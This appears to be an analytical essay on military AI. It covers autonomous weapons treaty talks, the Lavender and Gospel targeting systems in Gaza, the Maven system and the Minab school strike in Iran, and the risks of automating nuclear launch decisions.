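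Progress in AI has weakened some of Sharkey's objections. Current models can recognise a burial, and they learn from examples without needing a definition of a civilian in code. Sharkey's example of children with empty rifles remains difficult, because an image can't show that a magazine is empty or who ordered the children to carry the rifles. A soldier there might not know either, but could shout, take cover or wait.

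Arkin's comparison also leaves out a third option, a person who operates a drone from a distant base. This operator is in no danger and so has no need to shoot first, and the military gets this benefit without automating the decision. But distance does not guarantee good conduct. The Americans who watched the car in Kabul were in no danger from it, and a UN commission found in 2025 that Russian drone operators had deliberately hunted civilians in Kherson. A machine that refused to attack anyone it could identify as a civilian might have saved lives there, but only if commanders had chosen to use it.

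Evidence could settle the disagreement over accuracy, and Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines can meet the standard. Until someone tests the machines on people whose status is known, the base rate is a good reason not to let them select human targets by themselves. It is a weaker reason to reject software that warns against an attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes hopes for such uses and the reply that technology cannot replace professional judgment. CNA, where Lewis works, has proposed areas in which militaries could use AI to reduce risks to civilians. If software scans the video for children during the last minute before a strike, a false alarm usually only delays the strike. When soldiers are under fire, a delay can also lead to deaths, but the commander can still overrule the alarm.

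### The Red Cross position

The ICRC objects to leaving the decision to kill a person to a machine, however accurate the machine is, because this takes away human agency and responsibility and fails to respect the victim's dignity. Someone who shares Arkin's view can answer that a civilian killed by a less accurate weapon would have preferred the more accurate one. The two sides disagree about whether the way a person dies matters apart from the number of deaths, and testing a classifier cannot settle this.

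In a March 2026 paper, the ICRC (2026) calls for a treaty that would prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon. One is any weapon whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The other is any weapon designed or used to target people directly. The treaty would restrict all others in several ways:

- the types of target they may attack
- how long, how widely and on what scale they operate
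- the situations of use, which would exclude places where civilians or civilian objects are present
- human supervision, with the ability to intervene in time and switch the weapon off

A gun that defends a warship against missiles on the open sea could probably meet these conditions, but a drone that searches a village for fighters could not. The restriction on places reduces the base-rate problem by keeping the weapon away from large numbers of civilians. It is also the hardest condition to apply to air defence, because airliners can fly through the same airspace as missiles.

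### The UN talks after November 2026

States discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that already bans blinding lasers. It decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president renewed a 2023 appeal for rules by the end of 2026. They warned that the world was close to "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

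By then, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 130 countries in favour of binding rules. At the CCW's review conference in Geneva in November, it recorded 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating them. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the effort. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and that Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law already covers the technology. The majority replied that governments had not written those laws with automated targeting in mind.

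*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. It began the week as a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night its supporters gave up the word "protocol", accepting first an instrument with binding and non-binding parts and then just an "instrument". At about 2 a.m. the text still contained "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. they had been removed.

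On 21 November the conference instead told its group of government experts to "elaborate" an instrument, by consensus, in 2027 and 2028. The group's previous mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, so its task has moved from listing elements to drafting a text. States will decide only afterwards whether the instrument is to be binding, and Russia and the United States can each still block a binding result. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the decision a significant step forward. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding treaty.

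Løvold concludes that states that want such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. States did this with the 1997 treaty on anti-personnel landmines and the 2008 treaty on cluster munitions, but neither the United States nor Russia joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make the weapons less acceptable and bind many countries, but probably not those whose militaries are furthest ahead in building them.

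A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software like Maven, even if every state joined it. Bot Mutiny cites The Intercept's point that the UN definition requires one system both to select a target and to strike it. An army could therefore comply with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people while using software to select the people and soldiers to approve each attack within seconds. Those soldiers would still have a legal duty to verify the target, but their commanders would decide how much time they had to do it.

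## High-volume target selection in Gaza and Iran

The largest known uses of software that helps select targets but leaves approval to people have been in Gaza and Iran. Israel and the United States both maintain that people decided what to strike. A human is in the loop whether approval takes a few seconds or two hours, so the value of these approvals depends on how much time people had and what they could learn in that time.

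### The Gospel and Lavender

Most public knowledge of the Israeli systems comes from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers for two articles in +972 Magazine, in November 2023 and April 2024. The officers described the Gospel, a system that recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and Lavender, which marks people.

The Gospel searches intelligence data for signs that militants use a building and passes its recommendation to an analyst, who can accept or reject it. Aviv Kochavi, who led Israel's military until January 2023, said in an interview that the military had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said the machine produced 100 a day and that Israel attacked about half of them. The military says it attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023. That is nearly 430 a day, and finding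 that many targets at the old rate would have taken analysts about 300 years.

Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. According to Abraham's sources, it was trained on data about known members and looked for similar features in everyone else, such as sharing a messaging group with a militant or changing phones often. Officers set the minimum score for a possible target and lowered it when they wanted more targets. At one point the list of possible targets held about 37,000 people. A third tool, called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when people on the list entered their family homes, where the military often attacked them.

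These tools automated most of the gathering and analysis, and part of the choice of action. Officers still chose the weapon and authorised the strike.

### Twenty seconds per person

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, the military checked several hundred of the people Lavender had marked and found that about 90 percent belonged to the armed groups. It then let officers rely on the list without examining why the software had marked each person. One officer recalled spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women.

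At 20 seconds per name, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At two hours per name, 250 officers would need 37 eight-hour days. If the 90 percent accuracy figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it did not belong to the armed groups. If that figure came from a sample of 300 names, the estimate would range from roughly 2,600 to 5,200 people.

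The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name and people who had acquired a militant's old phone. Checking whether a target was a woman would have caught few of these mistakes, because many of the people marked were men and an officer could not tell in 20 seconds that a phone had changed hands.

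An accuracy of 90 percent would still be impressive for software that searches a whole population. In the earlier example of a district with 100 combatants, only 16 percent of the people flagged were combatants. But the 90 percent figure depends on what the checkers counted as membership. One officer complained that the developers had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. If the checkers used the same definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The sample also could not measure the list's accuracy after officers lowered the threshold.

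In Gaza, commanders made some of the most consequential decisions without the software. By Abraham's account, they set the limit on expected civilian deaths themselves, and in the first weeks they allowed strikes on junior militants that they expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. Even a perfectly accurate target list would not have protected those civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) includes weighing expected civilian harm among the decisions into which militaries are bringing AI.

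An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2026) warns that AI can work as a "permission structure" for targets for which nobody is clearly accountable. The officers' accounts fit this description, because the sample gave them a statistical reason to approve any name on the list but no information about the particular person.

### Israel's reply

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own rules. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

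Part of this disagreement is about terminology, since a database that scores people by their resemblance to militants is predicting who is a militant, whatever the military calls it. The dispute over review is more substantial. The officers described review as a 20-second formality, while the military described it as an independent examination. Both accounts could be true of different units or periods. The military could settle much of this dispute by publishing how long analysts spent on each target and how many they rejected. If 10 percent of the names on a list were errors, analysts who examined it should have rejected a fair number.

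In November 2023 the Israeli military described the goal of the Gospel, its target-recommendation system, as a complete match between the machine's recommendation and a person's identification. Such a match could mean either that the system is excellent or that analysts approve everything it recommends.

The deadlines in Gaza were partly real, since a militant who has come home may leave again within hours. But the military chose to attack people at home, and officers told Abraham that superiors kept pressing them for more targets. In some cases, despite the quick approval, hours passed between the alert and the bombing, and the bomb killed a family after the intended target had left. There was time in those cases for a second check just before the strike.

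### Maven in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces used the Maven Smart System, which had expanded far beyond Project Maven's original task of filtering video. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. By his account, it also helped rank possible targets, identified the unit best placed to strike each one, and generated courses of action that included the direction of attack and the munitions.

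Computers are well suited to matching weapons to targets. Suppose a bomber carries one heavy bomb that could destroy either a bunker or a radar, while a ship's cruise missile could destroy only the radar. A planner who picks the best weapon for each target in turn may use the bomb on the radar and have nothing left that can destroy the bunker. Software can compare whole sets of pairings, which people could not do by hand for 1,000 targets in a day. But it does not check what each target is, so if the list labels a school as a naval facility, the software will assign a weapon to destroy the school.

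In May 2026, Stanley (2026) told a congressional committee that better computer vision had not been enough for Maven, because analysts were working with slides and "eight disconnected screens". He said the breakthrough was building the technology around how people make decisions. DefenseScoop quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, as saying that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI does in seconds work that used to take hours or days.

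Reports differ on what the language models inside Maven contributed. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Anthropic's Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One (2026) considers such descriptions misleading because Claude was one component of a larger system. Just Security cites a sworn Pentagon declaration from June that xAI's Grok, another language model, had contributed to Maven workflows used to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. These reports do not establish that a language model proposed any particular target.

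The pace is better documented than the division of labour. CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven. The total reached about 13,000 in 38 days, or 342 a day, although *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) dates the same total to the one-month mark, which would make it about 430 a day. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports 13,500 American strikes, almost all supported by Maven. Some of these figures may count strikes and others targets, and one target can require several strikes.

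### How long each target could get

At the two hours per target assumed earlier, reviewing 1,000 targets in a day would take 83 analysts on duty around the clock. With 20 on duty, about the size of the team in the XVIII Airborne Corps exercises, each target would get under 29 minutes.

| Analysts on duty at any time | Staff in three shifts | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 342 a day |
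|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 29 min | 1 h 24 min |
| 40 | 120 | 58 min | 2 h 48 min |
| 83 | About 250 | 2 h | 5 h 50 min |

Central Command has not published its staffing or review times, so the table shows only how much review time different numbers of people would allow. A command with tens of thousands of personnel could have spent two hours reviewing each target. At the campaign's average pace, 20 analysts on duty could have given each target most of that time.

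The table also assumes that analysts start work when the bombing starts, but they can review buildings long before a war. If nine analysts had worked eight hours a day for 30 days before the attack, they could have spent two hours on each of the 1,000 targets. Spending 15 minutes per target on the last day to check for changes would then have taken 250 hours, or 11 analysts on duty at all times. A thousand strikes in a day therefore do not prove that anyone rushed the reviews, but analysts must do the reviews beforehand because they have little time to catch up on the day of the strikes.

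### The school in Minab

The Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab was struck on the first day. The site had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps, and American records still listed it as such.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2016 at the latest | Walls separate the school from the compound |
| 2019 | An American analyst notes the changes in a digital tool |
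| Later years | The building goes through several reviews, but nobody updates the target database |
| 28 February 2026, 9:45 a.m. | American and Israeli air strikes begin |
| 10:45 a.m. | Missiles hit the school, according to the provincial governor |

Amnesty International (2026) gives the two times on the day of the strike. The date of the separation comes from CNN, as cited in an essay reposted by the Dutch group Palestina Komitee. The Decoder describes the analyst's note and the reviews. It credits the Los Angeles Times but reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency was answering questions from Bloomberg, so the reporting was probably Bloomberg's.

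The analyst had used a tool that was not connected to the database the military uses to develop targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people typing in changes. A more automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Stanley praised Maven for replacing disconnected screens, but Maven's users did not see the system containing the one note that could have saved the school.

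*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a September Bloomberg report that satellite images had shown separate entrances, a playground and sports markings at the school years before the attack. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images from the past 25 years, which suggests that an outsider could learn a lot without secret data.

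The New York Times reported that the military had used seven-year-old images, according to The Decoder. But an image from 2019 would have shown the walls, because they had already been there for at least three years. Old images are therefore only part of the explanation. To catch the error, someone also had to question the label when looking at the image, or compare the image with an earlier one.

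People preparing the strike also reportedly bypassed warnings that their intelligence was out of date. Such warnings are easy to ignore if they appear on most entries in an old database. If 600 of 1,000 targets had a warning and each took half an hour to resolve, resolving them all would take 20 analysts 15 hours. A command that has not set aside that time will be tempted to dismiss the warnings without checking the intelligence.

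American doctrine also includes an optional procedure called *target vetting*, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for this target.

Someone then approved the strike, but the Pentagon has not disclosed who did so or what that person saw. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) also cites Bloomberg's report that Maven had recommended the site. Both accounts may well be right, since a person normally approved strikes, and a person who saw only the old label would have had no more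 basis for rejecting the target than the software did.

### The death toll

Airwars (2026) counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy. According to EconoTimes, a UN mission also reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), from the Iranian state media outlet Press TV, gives 168 deaths. Defense One gives 175, and the Arms Control Association more than 170.

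Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, including 123 children, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (*Bloomberg*, 2026). Reports of about 120 deaths usually include only the children. The Airwars figure is the most useful for comparison because Airwars updated it in October and states it as a minimum.

### The unpublished inquiry

In early March President Trump suggested that Iran might have been responsible for the explosion. On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible and that outdated target data might explain the mistake. Cooper later testified that the explosion "correlated" with an American attack, but he did not admit responsibility.

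An investigation separate from Central Command's own work also began in March, and its staff interviewed service members involved in the strike. The results stayed secret. In early July the Associated Press (2026) quoted an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. Later that month, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). CNN then found that the Pentagon had delayed a standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The delay mattered during the war because other entries in the same database could have had the same fault.

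Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported on 15 October that the Pentagon would withhold its Minab school report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) traces this to Bloomberg, which had learned that the report had been almost finished for months. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it by the end of November.

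### Human error and reliance on AI

The first detailed explanations blamed the strike on human error, including those from sources cited in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. The article explained that reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new images with old ones. In September, Bloomberg reported that investigators had also found compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

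Many outlets repeated the September findings, including Vedomosti and The New Indian Express, where Chennamkulath writes. Their reports add little independent confirmation because they all rely on Bloomberg and its unnamed officials. Still, Bloomberg's account probably deserves more weight than Semafor's, because it came six months later and drew on people familiar with a much more advanced investigation.

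The two explanations are compatible, since people left the database entry unchanged and software carried it forward quickly. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures and did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence. The essay reposted by Palestina Komitee says that after some people had neglected the database, "other people built a system fast enough to make that failure lethal".

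A 1999 bombing supports the case for blaming people, because it had every important element of the Minab strike except the AI. In May of that year, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had meant to select a Yugoslav military supply office, and the databases that should have prevented the mistake still listed the embassy at its previous address. An intelligence officer doubted the target and tried to raise the issue before the attack, but it went ahead.

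The main difference is volume, since the CIA had proposed that target as an exception, whereas Maven helped prepare thousands. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1 percent of the entries in a target database are civilian buildings labelled as military, and that a two-hour review catches nine out of ten of them. At 100 targets a day, the command will strike a mislabelled civilian building about once every ten days. At 1,000 a day with the same review, it will strike about one a day. If shorter reviews catch only half, it will strike about five a day. The first increase comes from volume alone, and the second could follow if reviewers have less time or trust the software more.

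The error at Minab was in the record of what the building was for, so better recognition software would not have prevented it. The building was where the database placed it, and the military hit the building it had selected. Air Force Times mentions Minab alongside Maven's 2024 recognition rates, but those rates measure how well the software identifies objects in images.

"Heavy reliance on AI" could mean several things, and the published accounts do not distinguish them well. Staff may have assumed that Maven had already checked the age of the intelligence. They may have seen its recommendation and stopped looking for contrary evidence, as participants did in the experiments on automation bias. Or they may have wanted to check but lacked the time. A better display could fix the first problem, while a lack of time requires more people or fewer targets per day. The full inquiry might show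 which of these problems mattered.

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran Project Maven in its early years, holds the command responsible. According to The Decoder, he told reporters that there was no excuse for its failure to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find people for the work. This shortage makes review harder to staff than the headcount alone suggests, since a command that needs 83 experienced analysts cannot produce them in the month before a war.

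On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. This was apparently the hearing described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026). The commission, a bipartisan House body that cannot write legislation, heard witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and other organisations, and put Abraham's article on Lavender into the record. Minab is good evidence for the witnesses' warning, and in one respect better evidence than Lavender. Critics of Lavender can hope that longer reviews would have helped, but at Minab an official who checked only the official database would have found the wrong answer however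 long they took.

### Who set the deadline

Some targets in Iran had to be struck quickly, because a mobile launcher can drive away and a leader may stay in one place for only an hour. Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, died in the first day's strikes. This time pressure does not apply to fixed sites such as a school building or a naval compound that has stood in the same place for decades.

The United States and Israel also chose when to begin. A planner could defend the pace of the first day by arguing that Iranian forces would disperse, hide or fire back as soon as the attack started. Boats and missiles at a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz could have threatened ships, so people might have died if the strike on the base had waited a week. This is a serious reason to strike many targets together, but it does not explain why nobody corrected the entry in the ten years before, when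 the command had enough time to do so.

Even on the last day, the delay could have been short. Suppose the planners had held back every building whose intelligence was more than a year old, and these made up 200 of the 1,000 targets. Twenty analysts, each spending two hours per building, could have reviewed all 200 in 20 hours, while the other 800 strikes went ahead on time. The analysts could have started with any urgent targets among the 200.

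For Minab, then, the available response time was long and the deadline was mostly a choice. It is harder to judge whether that choice brought enough military advantage to justify the risk. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who also testified at the September hearing, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". By late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were using the Strait of Hormuz. This counts against the hope that a very fast start would end the war quickly, but it does not show that a slower start would have gone better, since Iran might then have fired more missiles in the first week.

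### Changes at Central Command

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Maven's developer, Palantir, made dozens of changes to the system. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's report on these changes. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts determine whether a building has a civilian use. Central Command also uses more open-source information and has tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before anyone authorises a strike.

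This adds automation at the second stage, analysis, and uses it to slow down some decisions at the third. It could make human review much more effective. If the software flags 50 of 1,000 targets as doubtful, 20 analysts can spend two hours on each flagged target and finish in five hours. Without the flags, they would have to spend the same time on every target, which would be less than half an hour each. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically comparing targets with services such as Google Maps. Such a comparison might have found the public information about the school in Minab.

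Like any second check, this one works best with evidence the original recommendation did not use, because software that rereads the old database will confirm the old label. Public maps also contain errors, and an enemy could mark a barracks as a clinic. But wrongly flagging a target usually only delays a strike, so the command can have the software flag targets even on weak evidence. The command could measure how many errors the software misses by planting some, such as schools listed as barracks.

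The article in Foreign Policy In Focus calls for going beyond such fixes with a rule that would require a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave harm to civilians. A command would find it hard to accept a pause in all strikes during a war, especially while under missile attack. A narrower rule could pause strikes only on buildings with old database entries until someone had checked them. In early March, that would have protected civilians from a repeat of the Minab error while still allowing strikes on launchers and aircraft.

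The new version of Maven still cannot correct the military's official intelligence databases. An analyst may see Maven's flag, confirm that a building is a school and remove it from that day's target list. Unless someone also changes the database entry, the next planner will still see the school listed as a naval facility.

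## Nuclear warning and military competition for speed

In the war with Iran, the attackers chose most of their deadlines, but a president who learns that nuclear missiles may be on their way has half an hour at most to decide how to respond. That short response time is not enough to justify automating the decision, because a mistaken response could start a nuclear war and nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

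### Half an hour from launch to impact

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019), written by a former missile launch officer, gives a minute-by-minute account of how the United States would respond to missiles launched from Russia.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the rocket engines |
| 4 | Warning crews report how confident they are that missiles threaten North America |
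| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers get the president and advisers on the line |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–22 | The order goes out and launch crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
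| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to launch |

Only the president can order the use of American nuclear weapons. In *All the King’s Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council policy. Blair's timeline gives the president seven minutes to decide. NTI, a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear dangers, puts the maximum at twelve, while Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, puts it at two or three at best. The estimates may differ partly because of how much confirmation the president waits for. The radars may not confirm the attack until minute 15, and a president who waits for them has two minutes left to decide.

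As in the defence of a ship, the time available for a decision is what remains after the other steps. In nuclear warning, those steps can take up to 20 minutes, but a missile fired from a submarine can arrive in about 15, so there may be no time left to decide.

This deadline applies only to the land-based missiles. *Launch under attack* is the option of firing them after an attack has begun but before it destroys them. Submarines at sea can launch later, and in Blair's timeline they start after the first Russian warheads have landed. A quick order would not save Americans from those warheads, because American warheads would not reach Russia until 50 to 60 minutes after the Russian launch. At most, they could destroy weapons that Russia had held back.

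Physics therefore sets the deadline, but the United States chose to keep an option that depends on meeting it. Some officials have long disliked that choice. A Carter administration critique, published by the National Security Archive (2019), accepted that a president could decide within minutes but argued that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

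On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for air and missile attacks, showed a large Soviet missile strike. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of the American bomber and missile forces. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Within about six minutes, officers had checked with the satellite and radar stations and found that none had detected a missile. Data from a training exercise had got into the live warning computer.

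On 26 September 1983, a computer in a bunker south of Moscow indicated that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were tense. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported the alarm as false. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the satellite system was new and unreliable. Minutes later, the ground radars still showed no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket exhaust.

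In 1979 the officers had access to data that had not passed through the faulty computer. Petrov knew the system's history and had an idea of what a real attack would look like. A programmer could give software some of this knowledge, for instance a rule that an attack with five missiles is implausible, but only by thinking of the case in advance. Petrov's reasoning could also have been wrong, since an enemy might open with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. He later said he had been only about half sure.

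Both crews were also right to assume that the alarm was false, as every such alarm has been so far. If a real attack has a one-in-a-million chance of beginning on any given day, and the warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years, an alarm has only about a 0.4 percent chance of being real. Confirmation from a second, independent sensor that wrongly confirms one false alarm in 1,000 would raise that chance to about 78 percent. That would be high enough to fire a gun defending a ship, but a nuclear launch would carry a 22 percent chance of starting a war by mistake.

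If a crisis raises the daily chance of an attack to one in 1,000, the first alarm alone has a 78 percent chance of being real. An alarm is more credible in a crisis, but the estimate then depends heavily on a judgment about the other side's intentions, which satellites cannot measure.

### Automated detection and automated launch

Computers have processed nuclear warning data for decades, and few people object. Nobody could pick a rocket plume out of a continuous stream of infrared data by hand. It is harder to decide how many false alarms to accept in return for a faster warning.

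*Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a declassified set of American rules from 2011 that sets different standards for two kinds of missile warning. For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, commanders want the fastest possible report and accept more false ones. A warning of attack on North America has to be "unambiguous", and the system relies on both infrared satellites and radar to confirm it. The short-range missiles have shorter flight times, but the consequences of an error also differ, since a false alarm abroad mostly sends soldiers into shelters.

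Crews also confirm warnings by voice. In peacetime, an operator who warns troops abroad has to take two separate actions to release a message. In a crisis, the site commander can reduce this to one, which removes a safeguard when people are more likely to believe a false alarm.

Automated launch has a much shorter history. Late in the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched it on, the system used radiation, earthquake and air pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected one and could not communicate with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision.

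Perimeter reacted to explosions, whereas a launch-under-attack system would react to a warning. An exercise tape or sunlight on clouds could not have set off Perimeter's sensors. The system may have reduced the pressure to launch early, because Soviet leaders who doubted a warning could wait, knowing that someone would retaliate if they died.

States also have a motive to automate that is unrelated to speed, since automation might make their nuclear threats more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was threatening NATO with nuclear weapons. Some read that an automated system would carry out the threat. The experiments gave some, though inconsistent, evidence that people found the automated threat more credible or were more willing to give in to it. The public, but not the politicians, also thought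 it more likely to cause an accidental launch.

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) suggests that a country is more likely to automate if it fears that an attack would destroy its command system. By that reasoning, a small nuclear power with few submarines is more likely to automate than the United States.

### The proposal for an American dead hand

The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) nevertheless propose an automated system for the United States in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They argue that new weapons leave leaders less time to respond. Bombers took hours to reach the United States and land-based missiles take about 30 minutes, but a fast cruise missile fired from nearby might take six. If the president could no longer respond in time, an enemy might be tempted to strike first.

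They consider three remedies that don't use AI: forces that can survive a first strike, a policy of striking first when intelligence shows an attack is imminent, and American missiles placed close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. Their fourth option is a system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president approved in advance, and order the launch. They concede that AI is "no panacea" and say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, not which option the country picks.

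*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) adds two safeguards. In manual mode, the system would only show the president the response chosen earlier for the most similar scenario. In automatic mode, several differently designed algorithms would each have to recognise the attack, and a person would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

O'Brien (2019) replies in *Whither Skynet?* that the threat has changed less than they suggest. Russia's new gliding warheads are slower than ordinary ballistic missiles over long distances, so they would give leaders more time, and submarines have been able to fire cruise missiles at Washington for decades. O'Brien also doubts that software could handle the data in a real crisis, when the enemy would be destroying sensors and feeding false information to the rest.

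A missile that arrives in six minutes is the most serious part of the original argument, but it does not support automatic launch very well. At five times the speed of sound, a missile covers about 540 kilometres in six minutes, enough to reach Washington from the Atlantic. The nearest American missile silos are more than 700 kilometres from the sea, so the weapon mainly threatens the people who give the orders. Mobile command posts and a clear line of succession would address that danger without giving software the authority to launch.

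Requiring several algorithms to agree would not have helped in 1979, because all of them would have read the same realistic exercise data. If the algorithms disagreed, a system built to work without human judgment would need a person to make a judgment within a few minutes.

The manual mode is a better idea. Lowther and McGiffin point out that presidents do not take part in the regular command exercises and would face the decision without practice. Working through scenarios in peacetime would give a president hours to think about choices they would otherwise have to make in minutes. This practice requires neither automatic launch nor AI.

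### How one side's speed becomes the other's deadline

Lowther and McGiffin focus mainly on how Russia and China are shortening the time the United States has to respond to a nuclear attack. One option they discuss, moving American missiles closer to Russia and China, would shorten those countries' response time too, because the time each side has to decide depends partly on how fast the other can strike.

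Suppose two navies watch each other in a narrow sea, and whichever fires first can destroy the other's launchers. Both need ten minutes to order a strike. If one automates and needs only one minute, the other must match it or risk losing its launchers before it can respond. Once both have automated, neither has an advantage, and both have nine fewer minutes to check what they see. If they have ten tense incidents a year and the shorter check raises each side's chance of mistaking one for an attack from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, mistaken strikes go from about one every 50 years to one every five. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how automating can be a sensible decision for each navy and still leave both worse off.

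Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, has warned that such systems could start a "flash war", in which machines respond to each other faster than people can intervene. The term alludes to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when a large automated sale of futures contracts began in a volatile market and high-speed trading programs bought and resold the contracts among themselves. The Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points, much of that within minutes. Prices began to recover after a safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

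War looks more dangerous than automated trading in one respect, because a financial exchange can pause trading and cancel trades, but no equivalent body can pause two armed forces or cancel a strike. In other respects, the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trades take milliseconds, while missiles and ships need minutes or hours to move, which gives people some time between steps. The trading programs also had full authority to trade, and no country is known to have given software equivalent authority over nuclear weapons. A flash war is more plausible between swarms of armed drones operating close together, though the first shots could push leaders into a nuclear crisis.

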